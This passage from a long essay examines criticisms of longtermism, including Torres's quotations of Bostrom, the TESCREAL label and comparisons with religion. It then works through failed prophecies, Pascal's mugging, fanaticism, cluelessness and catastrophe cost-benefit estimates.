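Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Torres on the Effective Altruism Forum, objecting mainly to selective quotation. Torres responded by reproducing the first half of her reply with comments between the paragraphs. In the first comment, Torres pointed out that Bostrom, whom she was defending, was her boss.

Balwit gave three examples. Torres had quoted Bostrom as writing that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. The sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Balwit said that Bostrom was working out what follows from a moral theory he does not hold. Torres had also quoted Bostrom's phrase "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", which describes a disaster that destroys civilisation but leaves survivors who might rebuild it. Torres left out the next line,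 in which Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both such a disaster and extinction as unimaginably bad.

The third example came from the doctoral thesis of the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate more and so have larger effects on the future. Torres suggested that this supports white supremacy. Balwit replied that other things are not equal, since donations go much further in poor countries. She added that Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while he was a student living on about $20,000 a year.

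Torres replied that the criticism was aimed at a view, whoever held it, and that most of the case for longtermism depends on total utilitarianism anyway. Torres also thought that the words "unimaginably bad" contribute almost nothing to Bostrom's arguments, whereas "existential risk" contributes a great deal. Torres said that Beckstead's generosity did not fix his argument, because something is wrong with a theory if it implies that we should in principle care more about saving the rich, even if we should in practice help the poor.

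The answer about Beckstead is fair. Torres had quoted his qualification, and people do judge moral theories by what they imply in imaginary cases. The answer about the first quotation is weaker. Torres was free to argue that longtermists rely on utilitarianism, but readers needed to see the condition to judge that argument. The omission also matters to the comparison with religion, because without the opening words "for standard utilitarians", the sentence reads like a commandment rather than a conclusion from a premise that readers can reject.

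Balwit and Torres also disagreed about people who might live in the future. Balwit wrote that humanity's "potential" means the billions of people who would never get to live if humanity died out. Torres called such people figments of our imagination and said that longtermism turns the attention of rich white people away from the suffering poor and towards beings who may never exist, which made it "the perfect religious worldview" for them. Although this makes far-future people sound like gods, Torres also thinks that we should care equally about people whenever they exist. The disagreement is about whether it is good for more people to come into existence. Atheists argue with each other about this question in moral philosophy.

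### Seven movements

Torres, a philosopher, developed the comparison into a theory about Silicon Valley. With Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the ethics of AI, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and become something more than human. Rationalists here are members of the community that Yudkowsky founded to study how people can reason better. Gebru and Torres published a paper on the seven movements in 2024, and its title includes the words "eugenics" and "utopia". The paper explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. The theologian Oliver Dürr also finds eugenic ideas in transhumanism's history in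 *Transhumanism*, one of a series of articles on the seven movements.

In an article that Ozy Brennan quotes, Torres presents the seven TESCREAL ideologies as a new religion, with a heaven we build ourselves, invented by twentieth-century atheists who missed the meaning, purpose and hope that faith used to give. Brennan answers in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if a community working for a better world counts as a religion, "I'm all for religion".

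Brennan does find the acronym useful for identifying assumptions that opponents in the AI debate share, which outsiders can easily miss. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both believe that there is nothing unique about human minds and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections.

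But people can share some assumptions without sharing a creed, and Brennan accuses Torres of writing as if anyone who accepts one of the seven accepts them all. Many people who work on AI safety are not transhumanists. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become too strange. Some stop before they reach arguments about digital minds, and others before they accept that a larger population of less happy people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Brennan admits that few of them can explain why they stopped where they did.

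Others have made the same complaint about longtermism in particular. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres*, a forum post, argues that much of Torres's criticism applies to a kind of technological utopianism that some early longtermists overemphasised. *Response to Torres' "The Case Against Longtermism"* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they do not apply to later writers, most clearly Ord. Gebru and Torres's claim can also be read more narrowly. Globaia's digest of their paper notes that it concerns the ideologies behind the race to build general AI, and that not everyone associated with those ideologies believes all of them.

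Brennan also mentions studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel, who found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of theirs. In this respect they do resemble religious people, who try to live by what they believe. Brennan concedes that the danger lies in acting on these beliefs, since an argument that would be harmless in a seminar can do damage if a billionaire follows it.

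### What a likeness can show

Calling longtermism a religion would not show that it is false. Rejecting it on that basis would be the genetic fallacy, or something close to it. The same reasoning would also count against the concern for future people that some practising Christian and Jewish longtermists presumably owe partly to their faith. Cegłowski presents the comparison as one of his "outside" arguments, which are about what the belief does to people. He argues separately that superintelligence is unlikely, for example because a mind is too interconnected for anyone to improve it one part at a time.

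In "Is Everything a Religion?" (2015), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed how readily people call movements they dislike religions. If shared values, admired leaders and a sense of purpose are enough to make a movement a religion, then environmentalism and most political parties qualify. The comparison is informative only if it identifies something that longtermism shares with religions but not with every cause people care about.

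Longtermism can be compared with at least one real religion of AI. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church devoted to a future machine god. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he closed it in February 2021 and donated its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund. In November 2023 he announced that he was restarting it and that a "couple thousand people" were joining him in a kind of worship. AI safety researchers expect machines of roughly the same power, but they want to control them or to stop anyone from building them.

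Longtermists can point to other differences. They make no supernatural claims, they state probabilities, and they say they will change their minds if the evidence changes, as MacAskill publicly did about whether we live at a critical time. These are good replies, but the first is less useful than it looks. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, wrote a chapter on millennialism for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. He pointed out that revolutionary socialists and fascists had expected a total transformation of the world without expecting God to bring it about. A person with no supernatural beliefs can therefore still reason as these movements did.

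Hughes was interested in how this tendency distorts people's judgement of catastrophic risks. Some people become so confident of paradise that they neglect the dangers on the way. Others become so confident of doom that they see no point in acting, or wait for a saviour to act for them. He concluded that people who study catastrophic risks should learn to recognise these distortions in their own thinking, not that the risks are imaginary. On this view, the comparison with religion gives longtermists a reason to check for these distortions, but does not show that they are present.

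Stating a probability does not correct these biases either. A number can make a guess look scientific, and no experiment will show whether Ord's one in six was right. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) repeated the remark. It was less true by then, since researchers can experiment on existing AI systems, though not on a superintelligence.

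Yudkowsky gave his own followers a similar warning in "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult" (2007). He argued that any group with an unusual goal will slide towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting, just as a house warms up in summer without air conditioning. A good cause gives no protection, because the tendency is a human one. If he is right, critics should expect to find cultish behaviour among longtermists whether or not longtermists are correct about extinction.

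Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay mostly about AI's potential dangers, in which he asked people not to think about them in a quasi-religious way. He thought some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent during the wave of public worry in 2023 and 2024, and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Such measures would restrict his company, so he has an interest in making stricter critics look irrational. Still, he shows that someone can reject quasi-religious thinking about AI and remain worried about most of its risks.

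Optimists about AI sound religious too. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) describes people who hope that AI will overcome death alongside people who expect it to end civilisation, and finds religious language around both groups. If such language were a reason to dismiss the fear, it would be an equally good reason to dismiss the hope. The Vatican treated the worship of AI separately from its dangers in *Antiqua et nova*, its January 2025 note on AI. It condemned putting a human artefact in God's place as idolatry, and said that researchers' concern about weapons that could threaten humanity's survival deserved serious attention.

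### The record of failed prophecies

A sceptic might argue more simply that people have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, took the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel to mean years, counted them from 457 BC, and told his followers to expect Christ in about 1843. They later settled on 22 October 1844. The radio preacher Harold Camping chose 21 May 2011. Secular predictions have failed too. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and the young Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology.

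How much these failures tell us about AI depends on how similar the cases are. Miller's error discredits his way of reading Daniel, and nobody derives the danger from AI by reading Daniel. Ehrlich and the young Yudkowsky are closer, because they extrapolated from science and technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 warnings like Miller's comes true and one in 20 warnings from people who study a new technology. A reader who is 80 per cent sure that AI warnings belong with Miller's should estimate

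0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 per cent. Counting the failed prophecies has cut her estimate to about a fifth of what it would be if she compared AI only with other technologies. To get it down to 0.2 per cent, she would have to be 98 per cent sure that the warnings belong with Miller's.

The record is also one-sided, because nobody would survive to note that a prediction of extinction had come true. Suppose there have been 50 such predictions. If each had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all 50 would fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If each had a chance of one in 1,000, it is about 95 per cent. The 50 failures therefore seem about 185 times as likely under the lower figure. But anyone alive to count will find 50 failures whichever figure is correct, so the count may seem to be no evidence for either.

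The philosopher John Leslie gave an example that suggests otherwise. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, and all of them miss. If they had hit him, he would not be alive to notice, but he would still be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, our survival is some evidence that the past predictions were bad. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat such cases.

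Even if the sceptic is right about this, the conclusion applies only to dangers that people have already faced. Humanity's survival past Miller's date in 1844 is almost no evidence about the danger from a machine that nobody has built yet. Predictions of smaller disasters are more useful, because people would have survived to record the ones that came true. Ehrlich's famine would have left many witnesses, so its failure to arrive counts against him as any failed prediction would.

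Some warnings also look false because people listened to them. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Someone who looked only at whether the disaster happened would count the chemists among failed prophets. But longtermists cannot use this excuse every time a predicted disaster doesn't happen, because then no outcome could count against them.

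Some of Miller's followers decided after 1844 that he had been right about the date but wrong about the event, which they now placed in heaven, where nobody could check. Longtermists can show they are different by lowering their estimates when the danger fails to appear. Tallinn said in 2021 that superintelligence would be an existential risk "in the next 10 or 50 years", a period that ends at the latest in 2071. Suppose someone put the chance of extinction from AI during those 50 years at 10 per cent, spread evenly over the period. If 25 years pass safely and she learns nothing else about AI, her estimate for the remaining 25 should be 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. If she still says 10 per cent and has only moved the end of the period to 2096, the comparison with Miller's followers will be hard to reject.

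## Should a tiny chance of saving vast numbers of future people guide action?

In 2007, Yudkowsky invented a case he called *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. You are almost sure that he is lying, but if you multiply the number of victims by even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth, it seems better to pay.

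The stranger threatens 3^^^^3 people, a number that takes only a few symbols to write. In the notation Yudkowsky used, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high. One common rule gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is, but a few more symbols increase the number of victims far more than they lower the probability. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow this rule might neglect everything else because of such threats. He said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the stranger.

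Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, and that his wallet is worth one happy day. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives

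10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days

in expectation, for the price of one. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could simply have offered more.

Dylan Matthews raised a similar objection when he complained that an appeal to 10⁵² future lives could be used to defend just about anything. A leverage penalty would block the mugger's argument, because it lowers the probability in proportion to the number of people at stake, but it has serious problems. Longtermists can also answer Matthews by arguing either that their work is much more likely to succeed than the mugger is to keep his promise, or that Pascal was right to pay.

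### Three probabilities

People who say that the chance of preventing extinction is tiny may mean the chance that a catastrophe happens, that a whole field's work averts it, or that one person's contribution does. These chances differ greatly in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI. A $10,000 donation would fund one part in 100,000 of the $1 billion of spending they considered.

| Event | Chance |
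|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 billion of spending averts one | 1 in 100,000 |
| A $10,000 donation averts one | 1 in 10 billion |

Like the donor, a voter has only a tiny chance of making a difference. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose the better candidate would have been worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, or $300 billion in total. An average vote was then worth $5,000 in expectation. Someone who votes for this reason has not fallen for a mugger's trick. Her chance is small because millions of others also vote, and together the voters certainly decide who wins.

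AI safety researchers cannot be as sure as voters that their joint effort decides anything. If their whole field had only a one in a quadrillion chance of averting a catastrophe, each researcher's chance would be tiny even if she had no colleagues. The comparison with voting therefore helps longtermists only if the field's chance is reasonably high, as many of them think it is. Ord's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, one in ten, is a hundred times the figure in the table, and people who expect a risk that large often think that good research could noticeably reduce it.

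Yudkowsky, too, says that people who work on existential risk should not argue from small probabilities of large impacts. He coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for reasoning he considered a fallacy. He thinks some work against extinction has at least a moderate chance of success, so donors should fund that work before any long shot.

### Evidence that the work helps

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was more doubtful about the field's chance. In a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, he argued that when a charity's impact is very hard to estimate, an impressive figure mostly reflects error in the estimate. He said donors should combine the figure with what they already know about how much good charities usually do.

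Suppose she thinks that a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, and that charities vary around this in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then tells her that a particular charity does 10 units. If estimates of this kind have a standard error of 1, she should give the claim and her prior equal weight, and expect 5.5 units. If the standard error is 10, the claim gets only a hundredth of the weight of her prior, and she should expect

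(1 + 10/100) / (1 + 1/100) ≈ 1.09 units.

If the claim is 1,000 units with a standard error of 1,000, her answer falls to about 1.001. A more extravagant claim changes her answer less because it is also more uncertain.

This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes a charity 1,000 times better than usual all but impossible, though some opportunities may be that good. If she used a curve that left more room for exceptional charities, a large claim would raise her estimate by more. Karnofsky's general point does not depend on the curve. He agreed that a charity should not lose support merely because its possible payoff is vast, but he thought the payoff could not replace evidence that the organisation makes a difference. He thought a charity that works on existential risk deserves support only if it makes a strong overall case for its likely impact, and in 2012 he concluded that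 the Singularity Institute had not. He later helped to run Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, so he evidently came to think that some organisations could make such a case.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story and asks whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. Pascal's friend Arnauld supposes that half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. The average chance is then about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶ and the mugger offers what looks like 1.5 days for every day's worth of money, the offer is worth only 0.75 days and Pascal should refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much for the offer to look equally good, which makes it worth about 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore accept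 the offer from the mugger who seems less trustworthy.

Arnauld concludes that people who compare bednets with speculative projects should often scale down their estimates for long shots. If someone is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low, her errors do not cancel out, because the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is nearly four times the middle figure. Scaling down does not solve the problem in principle, because however much Pascal reduces his estimates, some offer will still be large enough to make him hand over his wallet.

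### The argument for fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues for fanaticism, the view that for any modest good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certainty of the modest good. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, or to research on how to run human minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but success could allow infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic would fund the research even if its chance of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰.

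One of Wilkinson's arguments, taken from Nick Beckstead, is that a series of sensible trades leads to a fanatical conclusion. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), the devil offers the trades. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. You accept, and he keeps making similar offers, each for a ticket that is good for ten times as many years as the one before but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work.

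| Trades | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so each looks well worth making. But after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night. Anyone who thinks each ticket is better than the one before, and that "better than" is transitive, must think the final ticket is better than a guaranteed year of life.

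Most people intuitively think not. Wilkinson replies that people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good reasons to distrust our reaction to the last ticket, but the chain also relies on intuitions, including the intuition that 10⁶⁹⁴ years of life are much better than 10⁶⁹³, when nobody can imagine either. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find it easier to refuse one of the trades than to accept fanaticism.

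Wilkinson thinks other arguments are stronger, including one about consistency. If one gamble with people's lives is better than another, it should still be better when every outcome involves twice as many lives. He shows that an opponent of fanaticism must either reject this principle or accept absurdly sharp distinctions between nearly equal probabilities. At some point, a chance of saving an astronomical number of lives would be no better than a very slightly higher chance of saving a tiny fraction of one life.

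Another argument for acting on tiny chances relies on uncertainty about the past. Suppose a donor must choose between saving one life for certain and a one in a million chance of saving a vast number. She compares the options by how good the whole history of the world would be, and she is extremely unsure how good life was in ancient Egypt. Saving one life barely changes the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level, whereas the gamble has a one in a million chance of raising the total far above it. If her uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough, the gamble gives her at least as good a chance of reaching every level, and a better chance of reaching some. It is very hard to deny that such an option is better. So even a donor who rejects fanaticism must choose the gamble, because she is unsure about the lives of people she cannot affect.

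Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the Bronze Age cities of the Indus Valley, about which we know less. The donor could spend years studying them before she chose. If she rejects fanaticism and thinks that a known past should not affect her choice, she can predict that she would find the gamble no better than saving one life, whatever she discovered. But until she does the research, she has to say it is better. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. His argument depends on an unusual sort of uncertainty, in which extreme values remain fairly likely. He answers that a reasonable person should give such a distribution some small credence, and that this is enough.

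### What the alternatives cost

Beckstead and Thomas are less willing to choose. They prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. What they call a reckless theory is nearly the same as a fanatical one. A timid theory sometimes forbids accepting a slightly lower chance of a good outcome, however much larger the outcome would become. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

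The usual way to be timid is to cap how valuable an outcome can be. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the cap, and you are offered a choice of two coin tosses. The first gives you ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The extra years add almost nothing so close to the cap, so you must choose the first toss to avoid risking one more second of misery. A cap on the value of the whole world also makes the importance of relieving poverty depend on whether many wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago.

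Timid people can still favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that life in the past was good too, but there is a small chance that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. If the records are true, the world is already close to the maximum value it can have, so a benefit to everyone alive adds hardly anything. A timid utopian might therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the records were faked.

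Recklessness leads to trouble in the St Petersburg game, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Anyone who maximises expected value will therefore prefer the gamble to any prize it could pay. Whatever she wins, she will want to return it and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory leads either to this result or to something worse.

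The reckless will also prefer even the slightest chance of an infinite good to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants of ours who are nearly certain that nobody can create infinite value. They could spend their resources on a utopia, but if they are reckless they will probably spend almost everything on looking for a way to create infinite value, even as the search becomes more and more hopeless. Recklessness may make less difference to what people do today, since a civilisation that survives and flourishes is in the best position to find an infinite good, if there is one. But their reasons would still be strange, and the main reason not to smoke might be that you could live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite happiness.

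Beckstead and Thomas do not examine non-transitivity closely, although they think one could reasonably find it more plausible after seeing the problems with the other two options. The standard objection is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with what she had at the start.

It may not even be possible to stay neutral. Some philosophers think that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should average the values the theories assign, weighted by how strongly she believes each theory. If one theory has no ceiling on value, the average has none either, so a person who follows this method and has even the slightest belief in a reckless theory will act recklessly. Beckstead and Thomas take this partly as a reason to doubt that we should average moral theories at all.

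Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more relaxed conclusion from their paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, and that we can rationally set it aside when it gives bad results for enormous values. This is an appealing way to deal with the mugger, but it is less helpful to a foundation dividing its money between bednets and pandemic research, which needs to know where the theory stops working. Christian Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that people who dislike fanaticism should not commit to anti-fanaticism, because it conflicts with three very plausible principles. He suggests a middle position on which a person may have no settled preference between a certain modest benefit and a tiny chance of an enormous one.

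### Ignoring small probabilities

Many people first think it sensible to treat a small enough probability as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defended it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who can make similar bets repeatedly, since her average winnings will eventually approach the expected value. But we each live only once, and nobody lives long enough to make a one in a quadrillion bet enough times to expect a win.

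Wilkinson answers that this may be right when people choose for themselves, but that the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all take good long shots, some will succeed. This is a fair reply if the long shots are independent. It is a weaker defence of work on extinction, because the researchers are all betting on the same event, and if it happens there will be no later chance to recover the loss.

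The bigger difficulty with Monton's proposal is that the size of a probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A constant extinction risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a million, the century's risk counts, but a person who considered it a minute at a time would ignore the risk in every minute, and so in the whole century. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about good outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well worth having, yet those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely.

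They describe a better version of the rule, which ignores the most extreme outcomes rather than every improbable one. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, it disregards the best outcomes whose combined probability is below that, and likewise the worst, except to break ties. How finely the outcomes are divided no longer matters. But a tiny difference in probability at the threshold can still make a huge difference to how an option is valued. If a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one life.

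Rules that ignore tiny chances can also fail when everyone in a group follows them. Suppose that each of a million people can lower a risk by one in ten million, and that all of them ignore any chance below one in a million. Nobody helps, although together they could have lowered the risk by ten percentage points. They could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together, which is how most of us think about voting. If a group of longtermists does the same, a critic who wants to ignore their work has to show that the group's combined chance of success is negligible.

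It is also unclear where the threshold should be. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which would lead society to disregard the possible benefit of Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of AI spending. A threshold of one in a quadrillion would be low enough to count the possible benefit of even the $10,000 donation, but high enough for Pascal to refuse the mugger.

### How much depends on tiny probabilities?

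According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a forum post about Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is among the strongest objections to strong longtermism. In one reply, they cite Wilkinson and suggest that perhaps we should be fanatics on balance. They also doubt that their argument needs fanaticism. They point out that cycling 35 miles carries roughly a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They believe society can lower existential risk by more than one in a million. They are less sure about individual donors, whose chances are far smaller.

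Tarsney tested how much the case relies on small chances in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). He compared spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on helping people now. He deliberately chose a low estimate of the first option's effect, assuming it would raise the chance of civilisation surviving the next thousand years by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The figure follows if ten billion people working on survival for a thousand years would raise that chance by one percentage point, and $1 million pays for 20 of those ten trillion years of work.

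He then allowed for later events that would cancel the benefit. Humanity might survive this threat and die out from another, or a new civilisation might have replaced ours if we had perished. Let r be the chance of such an event each year. If it is constant, the benefit lasts for 1/r years on average. With ten billion people alive at a time, the gain is therefore about

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁰ / r = 0.0002/r years of life.

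At $100 for each year of life saved, bednets would provide 10,000 years for the same money. The longtermist option would match this only if r were as low as 1 in 50 million a year. These are round numbers, but Tarsney gets a similar result, on the order of 1 in 100 million, for a civilisation that never expands. If risk stayed at 20 per cent a century, the longtermist option would gain about five weeks of life.

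The result is very different if people settle other stars, because the number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of time. Longtermist spending then has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or a little over 1 per cent a century. Someone who is unsure about r and about space settlement should average over the possibilities, and the futures in which humanity is both safe and enormous dominate the average. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust if we maximise expected value, but that on some widely held views about the future it depends heavily on minuscule chances of astronomical payoffs. A person who thought such a future had a one in 1,000 chance would be relying on a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is lower than the one Pascal gave to his mugger.

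Most of that improbability comes from Tarsney's cautious starting point. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate for AI, $1 million lowers the risk by about 10⁻⁸, which is 500,000 times his figure. The gain from a civilisation that stays on Earth is then 100/r years of life, which matches bednets even if r is as high as 1 per cent a year. So whether longtermists need fanaticism depends mostly on how effective their work is, which is what Karnofsky wanted evidence of. Longtermists have little need of Wilkinson's conclusion if they accept Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, but they do need it if they think the work achieves as little as Tarsney assumed for the sake of argument, unless they are confident that humanity will become both very safe and very large.

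### Effects nobody can foresee

All these calculations assume that we know which actions make extinction less likely. The philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the unforeseeable effects of an action may far outweigh the ones we intend. Critics conclude that we are clueless about what would help the far future.

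Hilary Greaves gave the standard reply to Lenman in *Cluelessness* (2016). The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than among the descendants of people who would have lived if she had died. Such possibilities are equally likely either way, so they cancel out in expectation and he can ignore them. Greaves thinks cases are harder when we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make AI systems easier to sell and so speed up a dangerous race.

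A large future doesn't make these cases easier to decide. Suppose a project has a three in a million chance of preventing extinction, and somewhere between a one in a million and a four in a million chance of causing it. With 10¹⁶ future people at stake, its expected value could be anywhere from a gain of 20 billion lives to a loss of 10 billion. If the future were a thousand times larger, both figures would be too, and the donor still wouldn't know whether to expect a gain or a loss.

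Longtermists can reply that she should look for work whose direction is clearer. It is hard to see how better ventilation in hospitals would make a pandemic more likely to kill everyone. She could also pay for research into which projects backfire. The problem also applies to every other use of her money, since bednets affect population, economic growth and politics in ways that nobody can trace over centuries. Cluelessness is therefore a poor reason to prefer bednets if she cares about all the consequences of her actions. It is a better reason if she thinks she may set aside effects she cannot predict and act on those she can. The reply also supports some longtermist work better than the rest, because it is fairly clear that hospital ventilation would reduce the risk, but it may not be clear that a new technique for controlling AI would.

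### Many small claims

Some philosophers object to adding up different people's gains and losses. T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician named Jones who is trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. In his view, it would be wrong to add up the viewers' small disappointments to outweigh Jones's pain.

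Emma Curran has applied this idea to longtermism. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $5,000 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20 billion, so even someone who will live in the far future can claim only a minute improvement in her prospects. If the same money would save a child from malaria, the child's claim is vastly stronger. If we must compare claims one at a time, the child's should prevail whether the future contains a million people or 10¹⁶. Letting many tiny claims add up to outweigh the child's would mean treating the child as the station would treat Jones.

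But a donor who gives $5,000 for bednets cannot point to the child she saves, either. Her money buys perhaps 1,000 nets, and each person who sleeps under one becomes slightly less likely to die. If a small chance of benefiting gives someone only a weak claim to help, then one patient who needs a $5,000 operation has a stronger claim than anyone who would receive a net, even if the nets would save several lives. A government that always reasoned this way would neglect vaccines and clean water whenever it could treat someone who was already ill, and more of its citizens would die.

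Longtermists can add that far more is at stake than 15 minutes of football. A person who dies in a catastrophe loses her life, just as the child does, and some philosophers think we should compare what people will actually lose rather than their chances beforehand. On that view, many deaths can outweigh one, even if no number of minor annoyances can. This is a good answer for people who will exist whatever we do, including those who might otherwise live under a permanent tyranny. It is harder to apply to people who will never be born if humanity dies out, because nobody would then have lost anything.

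## Does the case for reducing existential risk need far-future people?

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people alive today. Someone who thinks that nobody loses anything by never being born can still want to prevent those deaths, just as she wants to prevent deaths from floods and plane crashes. If that concern is enough to justify work on reducing existential risk, much of the dispute about far-future people matters less in practice.

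### A government's case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, test this with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe. For the next 100 years they use Ord's estimates: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 per cent. That leaves a 17 per cent risk for the century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if it is spread evenly. This gives an average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

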